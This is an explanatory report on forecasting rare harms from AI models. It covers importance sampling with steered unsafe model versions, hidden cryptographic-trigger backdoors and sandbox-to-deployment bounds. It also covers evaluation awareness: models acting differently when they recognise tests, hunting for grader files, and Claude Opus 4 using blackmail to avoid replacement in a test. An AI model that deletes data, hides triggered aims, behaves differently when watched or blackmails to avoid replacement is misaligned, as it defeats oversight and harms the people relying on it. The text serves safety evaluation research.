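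The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. The log-normal method is a simpler alternative that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Fit to the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Substances: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Substances: share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
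| Substances: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50. But 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been wrong by much more. When the team extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Underestimates matter because they make a system look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method did so in 72%.

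The errors for misaligned choices are very small partly because, in many of those tests, some prompt in the small sample had already pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%, which left little to forecast. In the tests where no prompt had done this, the average error in the probability itself was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal method.

For most of the substance tests, the team calculated the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. Because real instructions can take many forms, the team also ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the test took at least a million samples.

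The method assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who change their queries after seeing what works. The method also assumes that the ten riskiest test inputs follow the same pattern as the far riskier ones in deployment. Suppose one task in 50,000 contains a file that makes the coding agent fail for a different reason. A sample of 1,000 tasks will probably contain no such file, so the line will miss this failure however well it fits the ten points.

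For agents, another obstacle is that measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by plain repetition takes tens of thousands of runs of a single task. Jones and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could reduce the number of runs needed.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

In importance sampling, the tester samples from a process in which the rare event is common, then gives each result a weight to recover its true probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies this to one fixed input at a time, using a deliberately unsafe version of the model. For *k* responses *xᵢ* from the unsafe version, the estimate is

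(1/*k*) Σᵢ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *h* is 1 if the grader finds the response harmful and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability that the original model would write that response, and *q* is the probability that the unsafe version would. The tester can compute *p* and *q* by multiplying the probabilities that each model assigns to the successive tokens (words or parts of words) in the response.

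Suppose the coding agent receives one fixed task and can do harm in two ways. To keep the arithmetic simple, every response of the same type has the same weight.

| Response | Original, *p* | Unsafe, *q* | Weight, *p*/*q* | Count in 500 samples | Count × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes another team's folder | 0.00002 | 0.4 | 0.00005 | 200 | 0.01 |
| Erases the backups | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 50 | 0.04 |
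| Does no harm | 0.9999 | 0.5 | about 2 | 250 | not counted |

The weighted counts add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the true rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original agent, the tester would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harm.

The standard error here is about 10% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 900,000 samples to be that precise. In practice, the reduction in samples is much smaller because weights vary greatly between responses. The team found that its method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

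The team makes its unsafe versions by *activation steering*, which changes the signals inside a model as it runs. It compares the average signals for harmful and harmless requests, treats the difference as the direction that produces refusals, and partly removes that direction. Removing more of it produces more harmful responses, but also makes them less like what the original model would write, so the weights vary more. The team tunes the strength on a tenth of the requests. For flattery and made-up facts, it instead adds a direction associated with each fault.

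#### Failures the unsafe version doesn't produce

The method requires that the unsafe version can produce every response the original can. Suppose steering makes the coding agent often delete folders but never erase backups. The 500 samples then contain 200 folder deletions, with a total weight of 0.01, and the estimate is 0.00002, one-fifth of the true rate. The standard error is only about 5% of this wrong estimate, so the result looks more precise than the correct estimate did.

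A failure that the unsafe version rarely produces is almost as bad for the estimate. If the unsafe version erases backups once in 10,000 responses, each such response has a weight of 0.8. In 95% of tests, none of the 500 samples shows the failure, and the estimate is again about 0.00002. In most of the other tests, one sample does, which raises the estimate to about 0.0016, 16 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but a developer usually runs only one.

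To avoid missing responses that the original model can produce, the team can mix the original's probabilities into the unsafe version's at every token. The mixture can then produce every response the original can, though perhaps very rarely. If the original contributes a share *α*, the probability of a response of *T* tokens could be as low as *αᵀ* times its probability under the original. With an equal mix and 20 tokens, that is about one millionth. To check for harms that one unsafe version misses, the team could build several versions in different ways, such as steering, prompting and retraining, and compare the kinds of harm they produce.

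Grader errors can also distort the estimate. In the coding example, harmless responses have a weight of about 2, because the original agent produces them more often than the unsafe agent does. Mistakenly flagging one adds 2/500, or 0.004, which is 40 times the true rate. People should therefore read the flagged responses with the largest weights.

#### From one input to deployment

The team could check its results only where plain sampling found some harm in 10,000 attempts. It also reports much smaller probabilities, including one of 5 in a trillion, which it could not check this way.

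Even an accurate estimate applies only to one wording of a request. In the team's experiment with 25 rewordings, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer to one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. In plain sampling, with 100 attempts per request, the model answered 11% of the original requests harmfully at least once, and 61% when the team used the riskiest rewording of each.

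To forecast the risk from new requests, the team estimated the harm probability of many rewordings and found the share *F* that stayed below a chosen threshold. The chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds the threshold is then 1 − *Fⁿ*. This worked well on held-out rewordings, but the team had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so most held-out ones probably had similar rewordings in the test set. Real users would also ask about topics those requests didn't cover.

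Importance sampling needs access to the model's weights, and the team has tested it only on single responses from models that don't reason before answering. For an agent, the tester would have to multiply the importance weights across every step and simulate whatever responds to the agent. Small differences between the two models would build up over a long episode, and a handful of runs might then determine the whole estimate.

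### Estimating from the model's internals

Both methods so far need examples of the failure, or at least inputs that come close to causing it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center also tried to infer a rare output's probability from ordinary runs in which it never occurs.

*Quadratic logit decomposition* estimates the probability of a rare token from the model's activations, the numbers it computes just before it outputs a token. The method splits each run's activation into two parts, one along a direction that makes the rare token more likely and a remainder. It then combines each run's first part with every run's remainder, as if the two were independent, and counts the combinations that would produce the token. This gives *n*² combinations from *n* runs, so 65,000 runs could yield more than 4 billion.

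Wu and Hilton tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny compared with commercial models. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for random inputs of a specified kind, such as strings of Spanish words. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton established them with about 4.3 billion runs per model and kind of input, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

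Quadratic logit decomposition did better than plain sampling but worse than two forms of importance sampling, which search for inputs that produce the token and reweight them by how likely each input is. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue methods that use the model's internals, because search can fail. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of its probability.

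#### Later tests

The ranking of the methods depends on how one scores them. Wu and Hilton's score for an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* is

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so each method's estimates were adjusted before scoring, using the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They find that importance sampling over inputs often returns zero for the rarest tokens, and that quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate their probabilities because it treats two parts of the activation as independent when they aren't.

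Their alternative works toward the rare event in stages. It starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions kept at each stage gives an estimate of the probability, so 20 stages that each keep half would give about one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, this method did better than quadratic logit decomposition in the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because its errors tend to be overestimates. The new method also depends on a fitted model of which activations are typical, so any error in that model affects the estimate.

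The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now wants to avoid sampling where it can. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example of what knowledge of a network's structure could achieve. In the example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples in all, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure a probability that small. The multiplication is valid only because the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

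In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported that it could estimate the average output of some networks more efficiently than by sampling. The networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) are wide but simple, and they are untrained, with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer, without running the network on any particular input. ARC says in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the work also demonstrates estimating low probabilities.

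Trained networks are much harder, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still far from being able to assess a commercial model. *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of very small trained models, includes one with 432 parameters, and even matching the accuracy of sampling on that model would be a major research breakthrough. A developer preparing a release today can't use these methods to fill in a row of the risk profile.

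### Triggers that testers cannot produce

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) pursues internal methods partly because it argues that testing has limits. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a model that hides harmful aims and acts on them only when it receives a particular input. If the testers don't know of that input, or can't construct it, sampling and searching won't expose the model. ARC suggests that the trigger could be the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects someone to solve eventually.

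Suppose the coding agent destroys data only if a task contains the two prime factors of a certain 600-digit number. The testers can't factor the number, but the agent can check a proposed answer with one multiplication. The agent won't destroy data in any of their runs. Extrapolation won't help, because no task they can write comes closer to the trigger than any other. Importance sampling may correctly estimate a negligible risk for every task they try, but they can't write a task that contains the factors.

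The argument shows that such a model is possible, but not how likely training is to produce one. It also applies most strongly to exact triggers, since a model that checks prime factors would almost never act on the wrong input. A model that waits until it seems to be in real use has to judge an ambiguous situation, and may sometimes mistake a test for real use. ARC argues that even very rare mistakes would distinguish it from a safe model, because a catastrophic plan is too complex to arise by accident. An estimate could therefore be very inaccurate and still reveal the danger.

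Another reply is to widen the input distribution until every possible input has some probability. Wu and Hilton suggest this for models that behave well only in training. In random text, the right factors might appear with a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so sampling would never find them, but a good enough internal method might detect that the agent contains a check for them and a plan to follow. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be very strict, or strange inputs would cause false alarms. ARC also points out that the catastrophic inputs in such a distribution may be nothing like those found in practice.

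Another objection is mathematical. Calculating such probabilities accurately is infeasible in general, because a model's behaviour can depend on a problem that nobody can solve efficiently. ARC accepts this, but hopes that accuracy in every case won't be necessary. If training put a trigger into the model, information from the training process might reveal it. ARC therefore wants to build an explanation of the model alongside its training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

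Even that wouldn't be enough if the program that recognises catastrophes couldn't detect some of them. ARC also identifies a flaw in estimating layer by layer. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next computes it again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, but a method that doesn't keep track of how the first answer was computed would treat them as independent coin tosses and estimate a 50% chance of agreement.

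Jones and colleagues suggest using real inputs instead. After release, a developer could track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and act as it approaches a dangerous level. This could catch a risk that grows gradually with the number of users. But if only an exact trigger causes the harm, the probability would stay near zero until that input arrived, and the developer might get no warning before the harm occurred. The coding company can limit that harm by denying the agent permission to erase backups, which works even if nobody finds the trigger.

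## What must hold for a sandbox rate to apply in deployment

A sandbox count gives a correct forecast if the shares *wₛ* describe real use, the harm probabilities *pₛ* are the same outside the sandbox as inside it, and episodes don't influence one another. To forecast damage as well as the number of harm events, the developer also has to know what follows from each event. In practice this comes to eight conditions, each with its own check:

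| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The mix of scenarios is the same | Sort a random sample of real or pilot episodes by the sandbox's scenario definitions, and compare the shares |
| Tools, data and delays are faithful | Repeat recorded real commands in the sandbox, and compare replies, errors and waiting times |
| The model, instructions, permissions and safeguards are the same | Compare the two configurations line by line, and again after every update |
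| Episodes are as long as real ones | Compare the distributions of length, including the longest 1% |
| Users and attackers don't adapt | Compare the first and last weeks of a pilot, and let a red team learn from its failed attempts |
| Copies of the system have no memory or interaction that the sandbox lacks | Run several copies together for many episodes without resetting what they share |
| Harm events have the assumed consequences | Stage the harm on a copy of the system, and have the usual staff respond |
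| Behaviour doesn't depend on being tested | Vary the signs of testing, and compare the harm rates |

A failure rate depends on the mix of scenarios. For self-driving cars, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the probability of failure per scenario over the operational profile, the distribution of situations in real use. A test suite can include every type of situation and still give the wrong probability if their proportions differ from those in real use. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. A team could fix dozens of such faults without noticeably lowering the risk.

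Comparing each scenario's share of tasks in the sandbox and in real use only works if the scenarios are narrow. Freeing disk space might make up 5% of tasks in both, even though the disk is nearly full ten times as often in real use.

Delays are easy to leave out of a sandbox. Suppose a real backup takes 40 minutes, but the sandbox copy of the system finishes in two seconds. An agent that stops waiting after ten minutes might mistake a half-finished backup for a failed one and delete it, and no sandbox episode would show this. Singh and colleagues warn that average delays can hide missed deadlines, so the slowest replies need checking too. They also want separate evidence for each feature a claim depends on. Correct file contents, for example, don't show that the timing is right.

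The system's configuration is usually the easiest thing to compare between the sandbox and deployment, but it can change at any time after release. If an administrator gives the agent write access to one more server, the deployed system no longer matches the one tested. Human safeguards can change too. If the sandbox estimate assumes that an engineer reads every deletion request, the company should check how long its engineers take to approve one, because very fast approvals may mean they aren't reading the requests.

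Episode length can change the rate per episode by a large factor. Suppose the 12 deletions in 10,000 episodes came from episodes of 50 commands each, which is 2.4 deletions per 100,000 commands. If every command is equally risky, real episodes of 500 commands would have a rate of about 119 per 10,000. The rate would be higher still if the agent becomes less reliable late in a long session. The company can check for this by comparing the deletion rates of early and late commands, but it needs some long runs.

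Attackers reuse whatever wording works, however rare it was in past logs, so for attacks it is safer to report how many attempts a red team needed than to forecast a frequency. Users adapt too, and after a month without trouble, engineers may approve the agent's requests without reading them and give it riskier work.

Sandbox runs often start from a clean state, while deployed copies may keep notes and read one another's. *Remembering More, Risking More* reports an audit in which memory roughly doubled the share of unsafe responses. Sharing notes can also make harm events occur in bursts. Suppose a copy of the coding agent occasionally writes a false note about which folders are safe to delete, and each false note leads to 60 deletions. With an average of four false notes a month, the company still expects 240 deletions a month. But about one month in 20 would have at least eight false notes,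 and so at least 480 deletions, which would practically never happen if the deletions were independent.

An action's consequences depend on what happens after the episode ends. The company might rate a deletion as minor because it can restore the data from a backup. If it keeps backups for 14 days and nobody notices the deletion for 30 days, it can no longer restore the data.

A model may behave differently because it recognises a test, and this problem is large enough to need its own methods. The other conditions are worth checking separately because errors can cancel out. In the forecasts for GPT-5.4, only a separate replay showed that the environment, rather than a change in conversations, had caused most of the largest errors.

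### How far apart the two rates can be

Let *Q* be the distribution of complete episodes in the sandbox, including everything the agent does, and let *P* be the distribution in deployment. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in the probability of any event *A*:

*d* = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

Harm is one such event, so the real harm rate can't exceed the sandbox rate by more than *d*. With a sandbox rate of 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) and a distance of 1%, the real rate could be as high as 1.001%, about 1,000 times the sandbox rate. In a month of 200,000 tasks, the company would expect 2 harm events based on the sandbox rate but could get about 2,000. This happens if 1% of real episodes are of a kind that never appears in the sandbox and all of them end in harm.

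A distance of 1% is very hard to detect. If someone saw episodes one at a time, half from the sandbox and half from deployment, and had to guess the source of each, the best possible method would be right only 50.5% of the time. Distinguishing that from chance would take nearly 40,000 episodes. When GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated continuations of Codex runs, it picked the real one about 50.5% of the time. Even if no judge could do better, the distance could be as much as 1%, which is enough for the sandbox estimate of a rare harm's rate to be very wrong.

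*Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey of how machine-learning models handle new kinds of data, adds that the total variation distance tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from a finite sample. The distance is therefore more useful as a warning than for calculating a forecast.

### Separating covered and uncovered situations

A more useful bound treats the situations that the sandbox covers separately from the rest. Suppose no covered situation is more than *k* times as common in deployment as in the sandbox, and a share *e* of real episodes comes from situations that the sandbox doesn't cover at all. Then

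real rate ≤ *k* × sandbox rate + *e*

The covered situations can contribute at most *k* times as much harm as they did in the sandbox. The bound counts every episode in an uncovered situation as ending in harm.

With *k* = 3, *e* = 0.1% and a sandbox rate of 1 in 100,000, the bound is 3 × 0.001% + 0.1% = 0.103%. That is 103 harm events per 100,000 episodes, of which 100 come from the uncovered share. The next table shows what the developer gains from different improvements, per 100,000 episodes:

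| Case | Covered | Uncovered | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 3, *e* = 0.1% | 3 | 100 | 103 |
| Sandbox rate ten times lower | 0.3 | 100 | 100.3 |
| *k* reduced to 1 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| *e* reduced to 0.01% | 3 | 10 | 13 |

A developer in this position should look for situations that its sandbox lacks before it runs more episodes of the kinds it already has.

Information theorists call the general form of this bound the strong converse lemma. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) improves it for situations that are more than *k* times as common in deployment as in the sandbox. The lemma counts these situations' whole share of deployment episodes towards *e*, while the improved version counts only the part above *k* times their sandbox share. If nearly full disks make up 1% of sandbox episodes and 4% of real ones, and *k* is 3, the lemma adds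 4% to *e*, but the improved version adds only 4% − 3 × 1% = 1%. With *k* = 1, the improved version equals the total variation bound, so a developer can try several values of *k* and keep the lowest result.

*Distributionally Robust Domain Adaptation* (2022) derives a bound on the errors of prediction models that, for large samples, has only a multiplying factor. A bound on harm counts also needs the added *e*, because if the sandbox lacks a dangerous situation, its rate for that situation is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

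#### Estimating *k* and *e*

The company can estimate both numbers from a pilot. Its sandbox tasks were 50% code editing, 30% database changes and 20% disk-space work. If next month's shares are 30%, 30% and 40%, the largest ratio of deployment share to sandbox share is 40/20, so *k* is 2. The sandbox rate of 12 per 10,000 gives a bound of 24 per 10,000 for covered work. Weighting each group's harm rate by its new share gave about 20 per 10,000, which is a better estimate if the company knows those group rates. The bound requires only the overall sandbox rate, not the rate for each group. Since the overall rate is uncertain, a cautious developer would use the upper end of its interval.

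The uncovered share, *e*, takes more work to establish. If 3,000 randomly chosen pilot episodes all fit a sandbox scenario, the rule of three puts *e* below 0.1% at 95% confidence. In the table's first case, the covered part contributes 3 per 100,000, and showing that *e* is no larger would take 100,000 such episodes. The company could instead use a filter to send every task that fits no scenario to an engineer. Then *e* would include only the uncovered tasks that the filter misses.

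The calculation also assumes that a covered situation is as dangerous in the sandbox as in deployment. If imperfectly simulated tools or different permissions could make it up to *c* times as dangerous in deployment, the bound becomes *c* × *k* × sandbox rate + *e*. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues point out that no rigorous method exists for converting a simulator's fidelity into a measure of risk. The best substitute is to run the same tests in simulation and in reality.

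### What carried over in driving and robotics

Researchers in driving and robotics have run many such paired tests. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested two driving systems on a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles. One system steers directly from camera images, and the other detects obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a route around them. Both drove in pure simulation, in reality and in *mixed reality*, where the real car receives real sensor data with virtual objects added. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

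| System and course | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

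The simulated and real failures never occurred with the same system on the same course, so the simulation missed all 7 real failures and produced 5 false ones. A developer who compared only the totals across the rows (5 failures in 29 simulated runs and 7 in 29 real ones) would have thought the simulation slightly optimistic.

For the depth-sensor system, the team traced the failures that the simulation had missed to its overly clean sensor data. When the planner received the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs on the hard course. The team also fed the real car simulated sensor data as it drove. The camera system still failed all five runs on the hard course, and the depth-sensor system failed two of eight. Using a real car's movement didn't make up for the unrealistic sensor data. The runs are few and the car is small, so the exact failure rates matter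 less than the pattern.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies. In its terms, real failures that a simulator misses create *false confidence*, and failures that occur only in the simulator are *false alarms*. Only 61 of the studies report more than one type of measurement among sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, so most can't show whether a visible flaw in a simulator changes the result of a safety test.

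Failures found in simulation can still help find real ones. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a self-driving car repeated two tests on a track after failing them in simulation. Five of the eight track runs (62.5%) were unsafe, including one collision. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), apparently describing the same experiment, misreports 62.5% as the share of unsafe simulated scenarios that led to real collisions. The survey also reports that 93.3% of the scenarios that were safe in simulation were safe in reality.

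Robots provide similar evidence. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used a video-generating model to simulate what a robot's cameras would see. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and a real robot did the same when the team restaged the scene with props. The match shows that the failure can happen outside the simulator, but not how often it would happen in deployment. The simulated episodes lasted only 8 seconds, and objects sometimes appeared out of nowhere.

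Comparisons between systems often carry over to deployment better than rates do. Across more than 1,600 real trials, the Gemini team's simulator ranked eight versions of its robot model accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low, with one exception, but comparisons between the robot-control models still held. An error of that size may be tolerable for a robot that succeeds half the time, but the coding agent's deletion rate is 0.12%, so an error of 7 percentage points would be nearly 60 times the rate.

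Even a sandbox's ranking of models can fail to carry over. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with reality, using five robot-control models, nine tasks and 1,115 real runs. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the simulators' average agreement with the real rankings was 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. For tests that changed the lighting or image quality, one simulator's ranking had no relation to the real one. A little extra training in the best simulator raised its agreement from 0.70 to 0.88.

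In the best simulator, the kinds of change also had the same order of severity as in reality. Unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in layout, in the wording of instructions and in appearance. But changes in wording did about twice as much relative damage in the simulator as in reality. Three simulators are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can use the same test. The coding company could rank a full disk, a slow tool and a vague instruction by how much each raises the harm rate, and check whether the order is the same in its sandbox as in a pilot.

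### Judging a claim by its weakest evidence

A developer rarely has numbers for all eight conditions. Singh and colleagues propose a way to judge a claim by the quality of its evidence. A claim based on a sandbox has to separate what the system did in a recorded set of runs from what the developer expects in deployment. Six kinds of assumption connect the two:

- Fidelity: which features of the real setting the sandbox reproduces.
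- Coverage: which events and attacks the runs included.
- Observability: what the monitors could and couldn't detect.
- Containment: how much harm was possible during the runs.
- Transfer: why the results should extend to the real setting.
- Governance: who reviews the record, and how it enters the decision.

The framework divides the evidence into 15 dimensions, such as timing, reproducibility and attack testing. A reviewer grades each one as strong, moderate, weak or absent in relation to a particular claim, and treats it as absent if there isn't enough information to grade it. The claim can then be no stronger than the lowest grade among the dimensions it needs:

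strength of claim *D* ≤ min grade(*d*), for every *d* in Rel(*D*)

Rel(*D*) is the set of dimensions whose failure alone would invalidate the argument for *D*. Improving a dimension outside this set, or one inside it that is already above the lowest grade in the set, doesn't raise the limit.

One of their worked examples is an agent tested in WebArena, which provides self-hosted web applications, and ToolSandbox, which provides simulated tools that keep track of their state. The agent completes most of its tasks, and its developer claims that it is safe to use with real accounts. The evidence for observability and reproducibility can be strong if the task version is fixed and the records are complete. But the tests provide no evidence of containment, because they don't show that permission controls would limit what the agent could do with a real account. The evidence on attacks and consequences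 is weak if the tests also leave out hostile instructions hidden in web pages and irreversible actions.

The lowest grade is "absent", so the tests don't support the claim at all, and running ten times as many tasks wouldn't change that. They can support the narrower claim that the agent completes the recorded tasks with the permissions it had in the sandbox. To support the broader claim, the developer would first have to test the permission controls. Even with strong evidence on containment, support for the claim would rise only to "weak" until the evidence on both attacks and consequences improved.

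The rule doesn't give a probability of harm. Singh and colleagues also note that strong grades in every dimension wouldn't prove the claim, because problems can arise from combinations. The result depends heavily on which dimensions the reviewer considers necessary, and a developer has an interest in leaving out the weak ones. The framework requires a reason for each choice, but the worked examples don't test whether claims with higher grades hold more often in deployment. The framework also has no separate dimension for systems that recognise a test, so a reviewer would have to consider that under transfer.

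Safeguards can change which evidence a claim needs. Suppose the coding company claims only that its agent can't erase backups, because the agent's account lacks permission. The company then has to show that the permission system blocks every route to the backups and that the agent can't change its own permissions or use someone else's account. It no longer needs evidence of how the agent behaved in the sandbox. Singh and colleagues add that a safeguard needs its own evidence and can fail together with the system it guards. For example, a monitor that reads only the agent's report of its commands won't detect a deletion that the agent leaves out.

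## When the model recognises that it is being tested

A sandbox can reproduce the tools, data and users of deployment and still give the wrong rate for a behaviour if the model recognises the test and acts differently because of it. Researchers call a model's judgement that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*, whether or not the judgement is correct. A model may be able to tell a test from real use without mentioning it in its reasoning, and may mention it without acting differently, so evaluators need to measure the ability, the mention and the change in behaviour separately.

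Suppose, as a worst case, that the coding agent deletes data in 1% of the episodes it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of sandbox episodes as tests, it will delete data in 1 of every 10,000 sandbox episodes. If it mistakes 5% of real work for a test, it will delete data in 95 of every 10,000 real episodes, which is 95 times the sandbox rate.

### Telling a test from real use

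Researchers usually measure this ability by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. For an early benchmark in 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Half the transcripts came from tests and half from real use, with an even split between chats and agent tasks. Nine models judged every transcript using five wordings of the question, and two people judged them for comparison.

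The scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall, which means it would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time. Agent tasks were easier to recognise than chats. Gemini scored 0.95 on agent tasks and the people scored 0.996. On chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 and the people scored 0.81. The models' explanations mentioned formatting and synthetic web pages, and sometimes named the benchmark.

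All the models guessed "test" too often. This raises measured awareness both in the sandbox and in real use, so a high sandbox figure alone doesn't show that the two settings differ. Many models could also tell whether a test was about safety or capability. When told that a transcript was a test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the test's purpose 93% of the time.

Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and added two measures based on its reasoning. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete transcript and classed it as a test or as real use. One monitor searched the original reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Another looked for *metagaming*, or reasoning about the oversight process, such as how someone will check or score the work. The table gives the percentage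 of transcripts each measure flagged.

| Transcripts | Classed as a test | Says its alignment is under test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Scheming tests | 99.99 | 26.8 | 61.9 |
| Reward-hacking tests (chances to cheat the scoring) | 100 | 1.2 | 76.0 |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100 | 0 | 29.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9 | 0 | 1.5 |
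| OpenAI-Proof QA (internal questions) | 98.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| MonorepoBench (internal coding) | 99.5 | 0 | 16.9 |

The detector flagged almost every traditional test, but mostly because of obvious cues in their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would recognise a carefully built copy of an office. Some of the flags on real conversations were also understandable, because many of those users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

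Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test also prompts it to look for signs of one. The detector had the finished transcript too, while an agent has to act partway through, perhaps before it reaches the detail that gives the test away. The detection rate can therefore be much higher than the share of runs in which the agent suspected a test when it acted. A low detection rate is more reassuring, but only for models about as capable as the detector.

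### What the model writes in its reasoning

Explicit statements are closer to what the model considered during the run, but the table shows that an evaluator who counts only these can miss much of the model's awareness. In the reward-hacking tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 76% of runs but said that its alignment was under test in only 1.2%. The last four tests show zeros because they measure capability, so a model would have no reason to describe them as alignment tests.

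A model can also recognise a test without saying so. If a developer trains a model not to mention tests, or discards every run in which the model mentions one, measured awareness will fall whether or not the model has become less aware. Some automated auditors rewind a conversation when the model mentions a test, then try a different message. A report that counts only the last branch would omit the remark that caused the rewind.

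Another model usually judges whether the tested model shows awareness of being tested, so a change of judge can look like a change in awareness. A reader of *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* suspected that a different judge explained a jump in measured awareness early in the training of the open model Olmo 3, but the reply was that the same judge had graded every stage of the published results. A developer who compares two models likewise needs to use the same judge for both.

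Models have voiced more awareness of being tested during some kinds of training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes. These figures come from different models, so they don't show a trend. Hobbhahn also describes models searching for files with names like grader.py during tests. An agent that finds such a file can tell that it is in a test and may also learn which answer will score well.

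### When awareness makes a model look safer

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. One sign of this comes from Anthropic's 2025 experiments on agentic misalignment, which gave models a fictional office job in which they could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail far more often when it stated that the scenario was real than when it stated that it was a test.

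This split suggests that awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, but Anthropic didn't control what the model believed in each run. The model might have been more likely to treat the threat as real in runs where it was already heading towards blackmail. To show that awareness causes the difference, researchers would have to vary the model's awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

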